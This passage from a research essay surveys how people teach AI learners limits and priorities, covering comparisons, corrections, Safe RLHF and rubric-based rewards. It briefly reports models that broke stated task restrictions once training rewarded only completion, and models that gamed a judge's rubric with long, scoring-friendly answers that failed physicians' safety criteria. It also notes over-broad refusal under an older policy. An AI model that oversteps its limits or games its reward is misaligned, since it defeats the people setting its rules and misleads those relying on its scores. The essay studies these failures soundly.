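| 7 | 0.8984 | Yes | 0.8984 and 0.9063 |

Seven questions narrow the limit to a range of 1/128, or about 0.008. The same person has now conveyed the same limit with far fewer questions, so the hundreds of comparisons were due to the developer's choice of questions, not the person's judgment.

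The procedure requires someone to measure the risk of each answer and to find or write one with a risk of, say, 0.8906. The owner only needs to recognise an unacceptable answer. She doesn't need to know that the limit is 0.9, and if she did, she could write it down.

### When answers blur near the limit

Miller found that people can distinguish about six levels of a typical feature, so nobody is likely to tell a risk of 0.90 from one of 0.91 every time. Suppose the owner's chance of rejecting an answer rises gradually:

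P(reject) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − 0.9) / 0.02))

She then rejects 50% of answers with a risk of 0.90, 62% at 0.91 and 92% at 0.95. The chance that she gives all seven answers in the table falls to 12%. Early mistakes do the most damage. She has a 22% chance of rejecting the third answer, which has a risk of 0.875, and if she does, the learner never asks about anything riskier.

*Human Active Learning*, by Castro, Kalish and colleagues, describes a better learner, which keeps a probability for every possible limit instead of throwing away half the range. It asks about the point with half of the probability on each side, then updates by Bayes' rule. If 10% of the owner's answers were wrong regardless of the question, a bound the paper cites for a version of this method guarantees an average error of at most 0.01 after 48 questions.

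Blur is harder to deal with than a constant rate of mistakes, because the learner's questions move towards the answers she is least sure about. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, compare the problem to finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Leaving out smaller terms, their method needs at most about this many questions:

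questions ≈ 2τ(1 − τ) × ln(N) / ε²

N is the number of possible positions for the limit, τ is the rejection rate that defines it, and ε is how far from τ the result may be. Here N is 100, τ is 0.5, and misplacing the limit by 0.01 changes the rejection rate by 0.12. The learner would therefore need about 150 questions instead of seven, and about 600 if the blur were twice as wide. These are worst-case figures, and a learner that knew the shape of the blur in advance would need fewer questions.

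A cautious developer can also choose a lower τ. The owner in this example rejects 10% of answers with a risk of 0.856, so setting τ at that value would exclude nearly everything she might object to.

### Ranking answers and drawing a line

In another form of feedback, people give an order and a limit together. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a learner show people several words, which they ranked from most to least positive before marking the last one they would still call positive. The researchers timed real people on this task, but used simulated annotators, based on earlier human ratings, to measure how quickly the learner improved.

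| Question | Time per question | Questions needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most or least positive of four words and label it | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the last positive one | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed the fewest questions, but picking one word took slightly less time overall. For a limit on risk, marking where the acceptable answers end may be worth the extra few minutes, since a ranking alone never shows this. But judging the risk of four medical answers would take much longer than judging four words, and the simulated annotators could not get tired.

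### Which examples people choose

So far the learner has chosen the questions. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu let the teacher choose the examples. Each of 31 participants arranged photo cards of 31 objects along a ruler by how easily a person could pick up each object with one hand. Participants labelled each object "graspable" or "not graspable", then taught this distinction to a humanoid robot by holding up cards. The researchers asked them to use as few cards as they felt necessary. The robot only followed movement with its gaze, but participants didn't know it wasn't learning.

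A learner that knew the order of the objects would have needed only two cards, one on each side of the boundary, but participants used about eight on average. Nobody started near the boundary. Twenty people started with the most graspable object and six with the least. Most participants said afterwards that they had wanted to begin with clear examples.

These people had just sorted and labelled the cards themselves, so the inefficiency came from how they expressed the limit. Their approach may still have been sensible. Khan and colleagues suggest that people expect a learner not to know which feature matters. Two objects that are almost equally graspable may differ more in colour or weight, and the learner could easily pick the wrong feature.

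They model a learner that chooses at random among all the single-feature cut-offs that fit the examples. If the true cut-off is 0.5 and the teacher shows one example on each side, with values a and b, the chance of an error on a new object is:

error = ((0.5 − b)² + (a − 0.5)² + c) / (2(a − b + c))

Here c is the total difference between the two examples on irrelevant features. The table compares a learner that already knows the right feature (c = 0) with one that is also considering an irrelevant feature on which the examples differ by a third.

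| Examples | Learner knows the feature | Learner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.5% | 47% |
| 0 and 1 | 25% | 31% |

Extreme examples are better for teaching that risk matters, and borderline examples are better for teaching how much risk is too much. Fourteen participants started with extreme examples and moved towards the boundary, which serves both purposes. Three participants, all in the group that could explain their choices in ordinary language, used only positive examples. Those examples alone cannot show a learner where the limit of acceptable objects lies.

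By contrast, an annotator who has to find the owner's limit asks the questions. Castro and colleagues told 33 students that spiky eggs hatch into snakes and smooth ones into birds, and had them find the shape at which the outcome changes. Students who chose which eggs to hatch located the change more accurately than students who saw random eggs, as long as few of the outcomes were misleading. When 40% were misleading, choosing no longer helped, and students who watched a good algorithm choose did best. People can therefore search for a limit, as their ease with rules on one feature would suggest, but less efficiently than a good algorithm.

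### Inferring a limit from what people avoid

People also reveal limits by never doing certain things. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with a model of how someone would behave without restrictions. It then looks for a restriction that rules out much of this expected behaviour but nothing the person did.

In one test, researchers recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle and compared their paths with paths through the empty space. The method detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the blocked area and wrongly marked three clear places as blocked. Nobody had asked the volunteers to teach anything, so the test shows how much a learner can infer from ordinary behaviour, not how well people convey limits.

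For the medical assistant, the method would learn from acceptable answers that the owner had written. Suppose that without a limit, 10% of her answers would have a risk above 0.9. The chance that none of 50 answers would exceed 0.9 is then only 0.5%. But even if she has no objection to answers with a risk between 0.90 and 0.91, the chance that none of the 50 falls in that range is about 60%. She would have to write about 300 answers, roughly the number of random comparisons calculated above, to bring that chance down to 5%.

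A single lapse can also prevent the method from learning the right limit, because it accepts only restrictions that every demonstration respects. If one of the owner's answers has a risk of 0.93, the method can no longer learn a limit of 0.9. The opposite problem is that people often stay well clear of a limit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a benchmark based on recorded driving on German motorways, where one constraint is that cars stay at least 20 metres apart. If a driver always keeps 40 metres away, it is hard to tell whether the minimum is 20 or 30.

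Choosing which situations to demonstrate also helps when teaching a limit. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) had a learner pick start and end points for which a demonstration would be informative about an unknown constraint. It inferred constraints more accurately than a learner that picked the points at random, both in simulation and on real hardware.

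### Correcting a robot before it crosses the line

The best evidence that people can teach a limit by correction comes from *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024). The robots are given the task but not information about which movements are unsafe. When a person corrects a robot, the method uses the direction of the correction, such as "left" or "down", but not its size. The method assumes that the movement was still safe when the person stepped in, and that people care more about safety and less about the task as the robot gets closer to the limit. Each correction rules out some of the possible limits, and the robot continues with one near the middle of those that remain.

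Fifteen people from Arizona State University tried this in two computer games and with a real robot arm. In the first game, they used a keyboard to guide a drone through a narrow gate, and a trial succeeded if the drone then reached six targets in a row without a collision. In the second, they guided a robot's hand through a slot. They pushed the real arm by hand until it could pour water into a sink while moving past.

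| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Corrections in a successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

People can therefore convey limits to a robot by correcting it, at least when the robot can represent the limit and the person can see it. Participants in the games could see the gate and the slot, so they did not have to decide what counted as unsafe.

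The robot could succeed in the task without learning the whole limit. The targets in the drone game were higher than the gate, so the drone kept rising towards the upper edge, and people mostly corrected it there. The learned boundary matched the upper edge but not the lower one, and Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone puts a target below the gate. Participants had no occasion to teach the lower edge, much as random comparisons give an annotator few chances to show where 0.9 lies.

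Most of the failed trials were caused by people's wrong corrections, which made the robot rule out the true limit with no way to bring it back. The same thing happens in the halving method when the owner wrongly rejects an answer. Xie and colleagues suggest making the robot more tolerant of mistakes.

### Judging helpfulness and safety separately

For language models, the best-known approach is to have people compare answers for helpfulness and safety separately, as *Safe RLHF* (2023) did. Its crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Agreement may have been lower because people find it harder to judge both qualities at once, but it could also be lower because some people care more about safety than others, even if they all judge both qualities perfectly.

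The safety judgments train a cost model, which gives riskier answers higher numbers. The crowdworkers also label each answer safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the training loss for a pair in which A is the riskier answer:

loss = −log σ(cost(A) − cost(B)) − log σ(s_A × cost(A)) − log σ(s_B × cost(B))

The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below zero. This gives the score a natural zero, which comparisons alone cannot provide.

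*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that when two answers are both harmless, comparing them still forces one to have a higher cost. It gives examples of safe answers that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe. The comparisons are compatible with the safe/unsafe labels, because two answers can be ranked by cost and both still be on the safe side, with costs of −1 and −3 for example. But six answers to a question produce 15 possible comparisons and only six labels, so the comparisons can dominate training. The problem should be smaller with two answers, which produce one comparison and two labels.

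*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that these methods depend on someone separating safety from the rest of the task in advance. Researchers usually also set a limit on total cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) normally sets this limit separately for each simulated task. When it used a limit of 20 for all six tasks, performance collapsed in two of them, even for a learner that knew the true costs. A method that learned costs with the Bradley–Terry model exceeded the limit in all six, by 2% to 41%.

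### Limits that apply only on average

Safe RLHF limits the average risk of the assistant's answers, but the owner wants every answer to stay within the limit. If 90% of answers have a risk of 0.2 and the rest have a risk of 1, the average is 0.28, far below the limit of 0.9, even though one answer in ten is unacceptable.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, also use limits on averages. Their method makes a language model as good as possible on one objective while keeping the others above minimum levels. Let p be the chance that people prefer an answer to a typical alternative for helpfulness, and q the same for safety. In the basic form of the method, training multiplies the starting model's probability of giving the answer by a factor proportional to:

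exp((p + λq) / τ)

The constant τ limits how far the model moves from its starting point. If the average of q is too low, λ rises until safety has enough weight. But each answer is still scored by a weighted sum, p + λq, so helpfulness can make up for danger. With λ = 1, for example, an answer with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 gets a larger factor than one with p = 0.3 and q = 0.5. Agnihotri and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on models with billions of parameters. However, developers choose the minimum levels, so the experiments do not test whether people can teach those levels.

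Annotators could also say when two objectives conflict. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds "incomparable" as a possible answer for pairs in which each option is better in some respect. Under its model, even unlimited data of this kind leave some ambiguity. With two objectives, the learner can recover both, but the data don't determine which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers equally well.

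This suits an owner who hasn't decided how to trade helpfulness against risk. An owner with a limit would not call the answers in this section's first pair incomparable, since one is acceptable and the other isn't. If an annotator marked them as incomparable because each was better in one way, the learner could infer that the objectives conflict, but not that the owner had already decided between the answers.

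### The experiment that would test the hypothesis directly

I found no experiment in which the same people taught a threshold, a strict priority and a weighted sum under the same conditions, though a more thorough search might find one. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether people under-communicate certain objectives. Khan and colleagues come closest, but their participants taught only a threshold. Hüyük and colleagues have a learner that can infer a strict priority from inconsistent choices, so at least part of such a study could be done with existing methods.

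Researchers could explain one of the three objectives to each participant, check that she understood it, and keep the form of feedback and the learner the same throughout. The choice of questions can also favour one objective over another. For example, if risk has ten equally common levels, only one random pair in ten ties on risk, so someone who puts safety first reveals something about helpfulness in only a tenth of her choices. To remove this effect, researchers should compare participants with a simulated annotator who answers the same questions without error.

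## Writing the rule down and mixing forms of feedback

The owner of the medical assistant could skip the questions and write, "Reject any answer with a risk above 0.9." That one sentence conveys as much as hundreds of random comparisons. A priority such as "Safety first, then helpfulness" is just as easy to write.

This is a serious objection to the hypothesis, because it suggests that the form of feedback, not people's judgment, keeps limits and priorities out of ratings. But someone still has to turn the sentence into a training signal, and they can leave out the limit when they do.

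### How a sentence becomes a training signal

Developers mostly use principles, rubrics or specifications, and principles are the simplest. In Constitutional AI, as Coyne (2026) describes it in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, designers write principles, a language model ranks possible answers by them, and these rankings replace the annotators'. Like a comparison, a ranking puts one answer first even if every answer breaks the rule.

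A rubric is a weighted checklist, often written for one particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a judge model (a language model that grades answers) decide whether an answer met each item. They then calculated:

reward = total weight of the items the answer meets / total weight of all items

Item-by-item verdicts contain more information than a comparison. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the verdicts determine which of two answers scores higher, but that knowing which answer won does not reveal which items it met.

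A specification is a longer policy that the model learns to reason about. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI attached the relevant policy to each request and had a reasoning model write out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that also had the policy filtered out unsafe answers. The model in training then saw only the request, the reasoning and the answer, so it had to learn to apply the policy without being given its text.

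In a second stage, other models scored its answers for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both from 0 to 1:

reward = h × s

An answer with a severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is, as a limit should ensure. But an answer with a borderline violation gets a score between 0 and 1, so helpfulness can still make up for risk. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 earns 0.7, while a perfectly safe answer with h = 0.6 earns 0.6.

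Telling a model the rule is not enough if the reward does not depend on following it. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model received written requirements with its tasks, including restrictions on what it was allowed to do. Before training, it completed the task within the restrictions in 72.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only task completion lowered this to 25.0%, while training that also penalised violations raised it to 91.7%. The instructions were the same each time, so poor wording did not cause the drop.

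### One checklist item from text to training

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes every step from writing a rule to training a model. Suppose a user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" The checklist for this request includes the question "Is the generated text in Spanish?" and another about whether the translation is accurate and complete, each with the maximum weight of 100.

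The model in training writes two answers. A larger judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on each item 25 times, and the researchers average these scores to reduce noise. If a program can check an item exactly, they average the program's score of 0 or 100 with the judge's. They then take the weighted average across items and keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. Training makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

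The table shows scores for the translation and for a request to write a sentence with the word "dense". Skywork is a reward model trained on preferences.

| Answer | Skywork | Checklist program | Checklist judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Spanish greeting | 25.5 | 100 | 95.2 |
| Gibberish in several languages | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| A good sentence with "dense" | 33.1 | 100 | 97.3 |
| Another good sentence with "dense" | 8.0 | 100 | 96.6 |

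The program wrongly passed the gibberish, but the judge caught it. Skywork also ranked the translations correctly, but its scores for the two good sentences were almost as far apart (25.1 points) as its scores for a correct translation and gibberish (25.5). The checklist scores for the two good sentences were nearly equal, as they should be when both answers are acceptable, so training would probably leave that pair out. These are only examples that the researchers picked, but they illustrate how a checklist can represent a threshold.

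The researchers trained the same starting model with different sources of feedback. IFEval and FollowBench test whether a model obeys explicit constraints, while AlpacaEval measures the general quality of its answers.

| Source of feedback | IFEval | FollowBench (all constraints met) | AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 71.4 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 |
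| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 70.4 | 38.1 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 75.3 | 37.1 |

Training on preferences made the model slightly worse at obeying constraints, while training on checklists made it better. Using the judge without a checklist did not help, so the improvement came from the written items. But Skywork did best on general quality, probably because checklists leave out much of what makes an answer good.

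This supports the objection because users had stated their constraints clearly and ordinary preference training still conveyed them badly. It does not show that people can write good rules, because a language model wrote the checklists.

### When one item makes up for another

The researchers define an acceptable answer as one that meets every item on its checklist, yet they score answers by a weighted average. This brings back the problem the written rule was supposed to solve.

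One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics shows how serious this can be. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the right dose is about 150. Suppose answer A explains all this perfectly and then recommends 500 units. Answer B recommends 150 and briefly says why, without showing any calculation. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, they would score:

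| Item | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units (essential) | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part of the problem | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the severity | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the danger of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
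| **Reward** | | **0.81** | **0.49** |

The rubric states the right dose, but the answer with more than three times that dose wins easily.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in trained models. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, and a judge model scored its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

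| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with a limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, but one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
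| Rewritten groups that also list conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A weighted sum can give a reminder to drink water as much credit as the decision to send someone to hospital, and the reminder is much easier to produce. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

Changing the weights did not help, but changing how the items combined recovered about a third of the loss. This is good evidence that the weighted sum caused much of the loss, because the wording of the items stayed the same. An overall score worked about as well as grouping, so the result doesn't show that strict all-or-nothing rules are necessary. Even the best of these rewards left the model well below where it started.

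Items with equal weights can still have unequal influence, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out. If a judge's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when an answer meets one item, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it meets another, the first item has four times the effect.

Some methods enforce a limit more directly. In *CARE* (2026), breaking any hard rule reduces the whole reward to zero. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) raises the weights of "do not" items until an answer loses at least as much from a violation as it could gain by adding content. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) comes close to a strict priority by counting extra items only once the answer has met the essential ones.

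With the bicarbonate rubric, that last method would give answer A no credit because of its dangerous dose, but it would also give answer B no credit because the rubric lists the formula as essential too. The method enforces the priorities in the rubric, so it works only if the rubric's author knows which items really are essential.

A weighted sum ignores interactions between items. It gives full credit for explaining why a dose should be small, even if the answer then recommends a large one and the explanation is therefore of little use. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents such dependencies as a graph and adjusts each item's credit accordingly.

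### Finding the rule and fixing its meaning

People are better at reporting which features matter to them than at describing how they combine those features, so the owner may not know whether she has a limit or just a strong dislike of risk. Looking at examples can help. The checklist researchers compared items that a model wrote from the request alone with items it wrote after seeing answers of varying quality. Training on the second set gave better results on FollowBench (75.3 against 72.8) and IFEval (78.6 against 76.9), though not on a third test of instruction following. Because a model wrote both sets, this is only indirect evidence about people. But an owner would probably also think of more ways for an answer to fail after reading bad ones.

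Human experts do not necessarily write better rubrics than models. On a set of medical conversations, Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 34.8% after training on rubrics written by people and 35.9% after training on rubrics written by a model that could consult a good answer. It scored 32.0% when the rubrics were written by a model without that answer, and 23.9% when it was trained on a judge's 1–10 ratings instead of rubrics. In another test, removing the rubric items about common mistakes made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is difficult to write useful warnings because someone must anticipate how the model will fail.

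Organisations also revise their rules as they learn what they want. OpenAI's earlier policy required models to refuse requests that sought or closely resembled "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the test to whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to harm. A model that followed the old rule perfectly would refuse some requests that OpenAI now wants answered.

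The new wording still leaves the boundary open, because someone has to decide what counts as "materially". Yuan and colleagues show how much such a decision can depend on the phrasing of a question. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to reason about written policies, two questions that sought the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One sounded like an engineering problem and the other sounded more suspicious. The model answered the first in full and refused the second, citing the policy.

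Human annotators face similar uncertainty. OpenAI told the annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that the annotators could not tell from this instruction whether to apply the company's standards, their community's or their own.

A written rule replaces the annotator's reading with a judge model's, and judge models can disagree sharply. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judge models choose between answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing a rubric. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model 1.2% of the time and the other 90.3% of the time.

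Training can make such disagreements worse. Before training on the medical rubrics, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that an outside judge failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, this happened on nearly half. The model had apparently learned to satisfy one judge's interpretation of the rules. Training can therefore miss the owner's objective even when she states it clearly, so it makes sense to have a person, or at least a different judge, check some of the verdicts.

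### Whose judgment the rule replaces

How much a written rule can replace also depends on why a developer consults annotators in the first place. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

| Role | Why the annotators' judgments count | If the designers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | They apply the designers' wishes to cases the designers have no time to judge | The designers can overrule them |
| Evidence | They know something about the facts or about what a community thinks | The designers have a reason to change their minds |
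| Authority | They have a right to decide, for example as a representative sample of the public | The designers have a reason to comply anyway |

The InstructGPT paper openly states that its researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense for extension but not for authority, where removing people who disagree with the designers defeats the purpose.

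A written rule can replace extension most easily. If annotators only apply the owner's wishes about tone, she can write those wishes down and correct the judge model whenever it misapplies them. Evidence is harder to replace, because "never recommend a dangerous dose" does not list the dangerous doses. Unless the judge model can identify them, the owner still needs a pharmacist.

Authority is the hardest problem. Even a model that predicted every vote of a representative group would not have the group's right to decide. But the group can write the rule itself. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles, and the model that applies them extends that group's judgment instead of the designers'. This seems reasonable for cases the group considered, but less so when the model has to decide what a vague principle means in a new case.

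Writing a single rule can also hide disagreement. Pyatkin argues in *The Limits of Preferences* that annotators often disagree because their viewpoints differ, not because someone made an error. If half of a group thinks an assistant should discuss a sensitive subject and half does not, they may all still accept the words "avoid harmful answers". The way the judge model applies those words will then determine the outcome, without anyone having decided it.

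### What an ideal teacher could convey

Even with a written limit, the owner may want to teach the balance between other qualities by example. In a July 2026 analysis, Larian and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain possible after different forms of feedback. They assumed that the objective is a weighted sum and that the teacher knows the true weights and never makes a mistake.

Suppose the owner scores answers as h − wr, and her true weight w is 1. There are three possible answers to a question:

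| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Risk (r) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bold | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If she writes the balanced answer as a demonstration, the learner infers that it beats both alternatives. It beats the cautious answer only if w is at most 1.5, and the bold one only if w is at least 0.67. A single comparison would give just one of these bounds.

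But a demonstration doesn't show how she ranks the other answers. If she compares the two she didn't write, she prefers the cautious answer to the bold one, so w is at least 0.875. All three comparisons therefore leave a narrower range for w (0.875 to 1.5) than the demonstration does (0.67 to 1.5).

Larian and colleagues found the same pattern when a robot had to cross a small grid with two kinds of squares. They also considered corrections and emergency stops, in which the teacher halts the robot. The forms of feedback ranked as follows, from the fewest remaining possibilities to the most:

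| Amount of feedback | Fewest | | | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 examples | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Emergency stops |
| Unlimited | Comparisons | Corrections | Demonstrations | Emergency stops |

With 15 to 20 examples, comparisons had almost caught up with demonstrations. Comparisons do better in the long run because they can rank any two paths, while a correction ranks only paths with the same starting point and an emergency stop ranks only stopping against carrying on. Larian and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons leave fewer possibilities than any other form of feedback, unless that form already implies every ranking.

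The choice of situations can matter more than the form of feedback. In grids with lava, the robot learned better from emergency stops than from comparisons when both came from random situations. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, while few random pairs of paths differed in how much lava they touched. When an algorithm chose the grids and the feedback, the robot made almost no serious mistakes in new grids, whichever of the four forms it learned from.

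### What people convey in practice

These results describe what a form of feedback could convey, but people may convey much less through it. Suppose the owner struggles to phrase the balanced answer and writes the cautious one instead. The learner then infers that w is at least 1.5, which rules out her true weight. If she had compared finished answers, she would only have had to recognise the better one. Demonstrations may therefore lose their advantage with people who cannot produce the behaviour they want, like the users who had to carry coffee with an awkward joystick.

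Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work. An ideal teacher could still serve as the error-free baseline in an experiment with real people. But their analysis assumes a weighted sum, so its ranking may not hold for limits or strict priorities.

Mixing forms of feedback can help because they have different weaknesses. In the medical experiment, every reward built from rubrics lowered the model's appropriateness, but training on ready-made example answers raised it from 54.1 to 66.3. Training on the same examples also made the model worse at difficult science questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining rubrics with automatically checkable answers worked better than using either alone.

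For the medical assistant, a sensible mixture of feedback might start with a written limit on risk. A pharmacist could judge borderline answers to settle what the limit means, and the judge model could use those judgments as examples. Annotators would then compare only answers within the limit, so their choices would not have to convey the limit itself.
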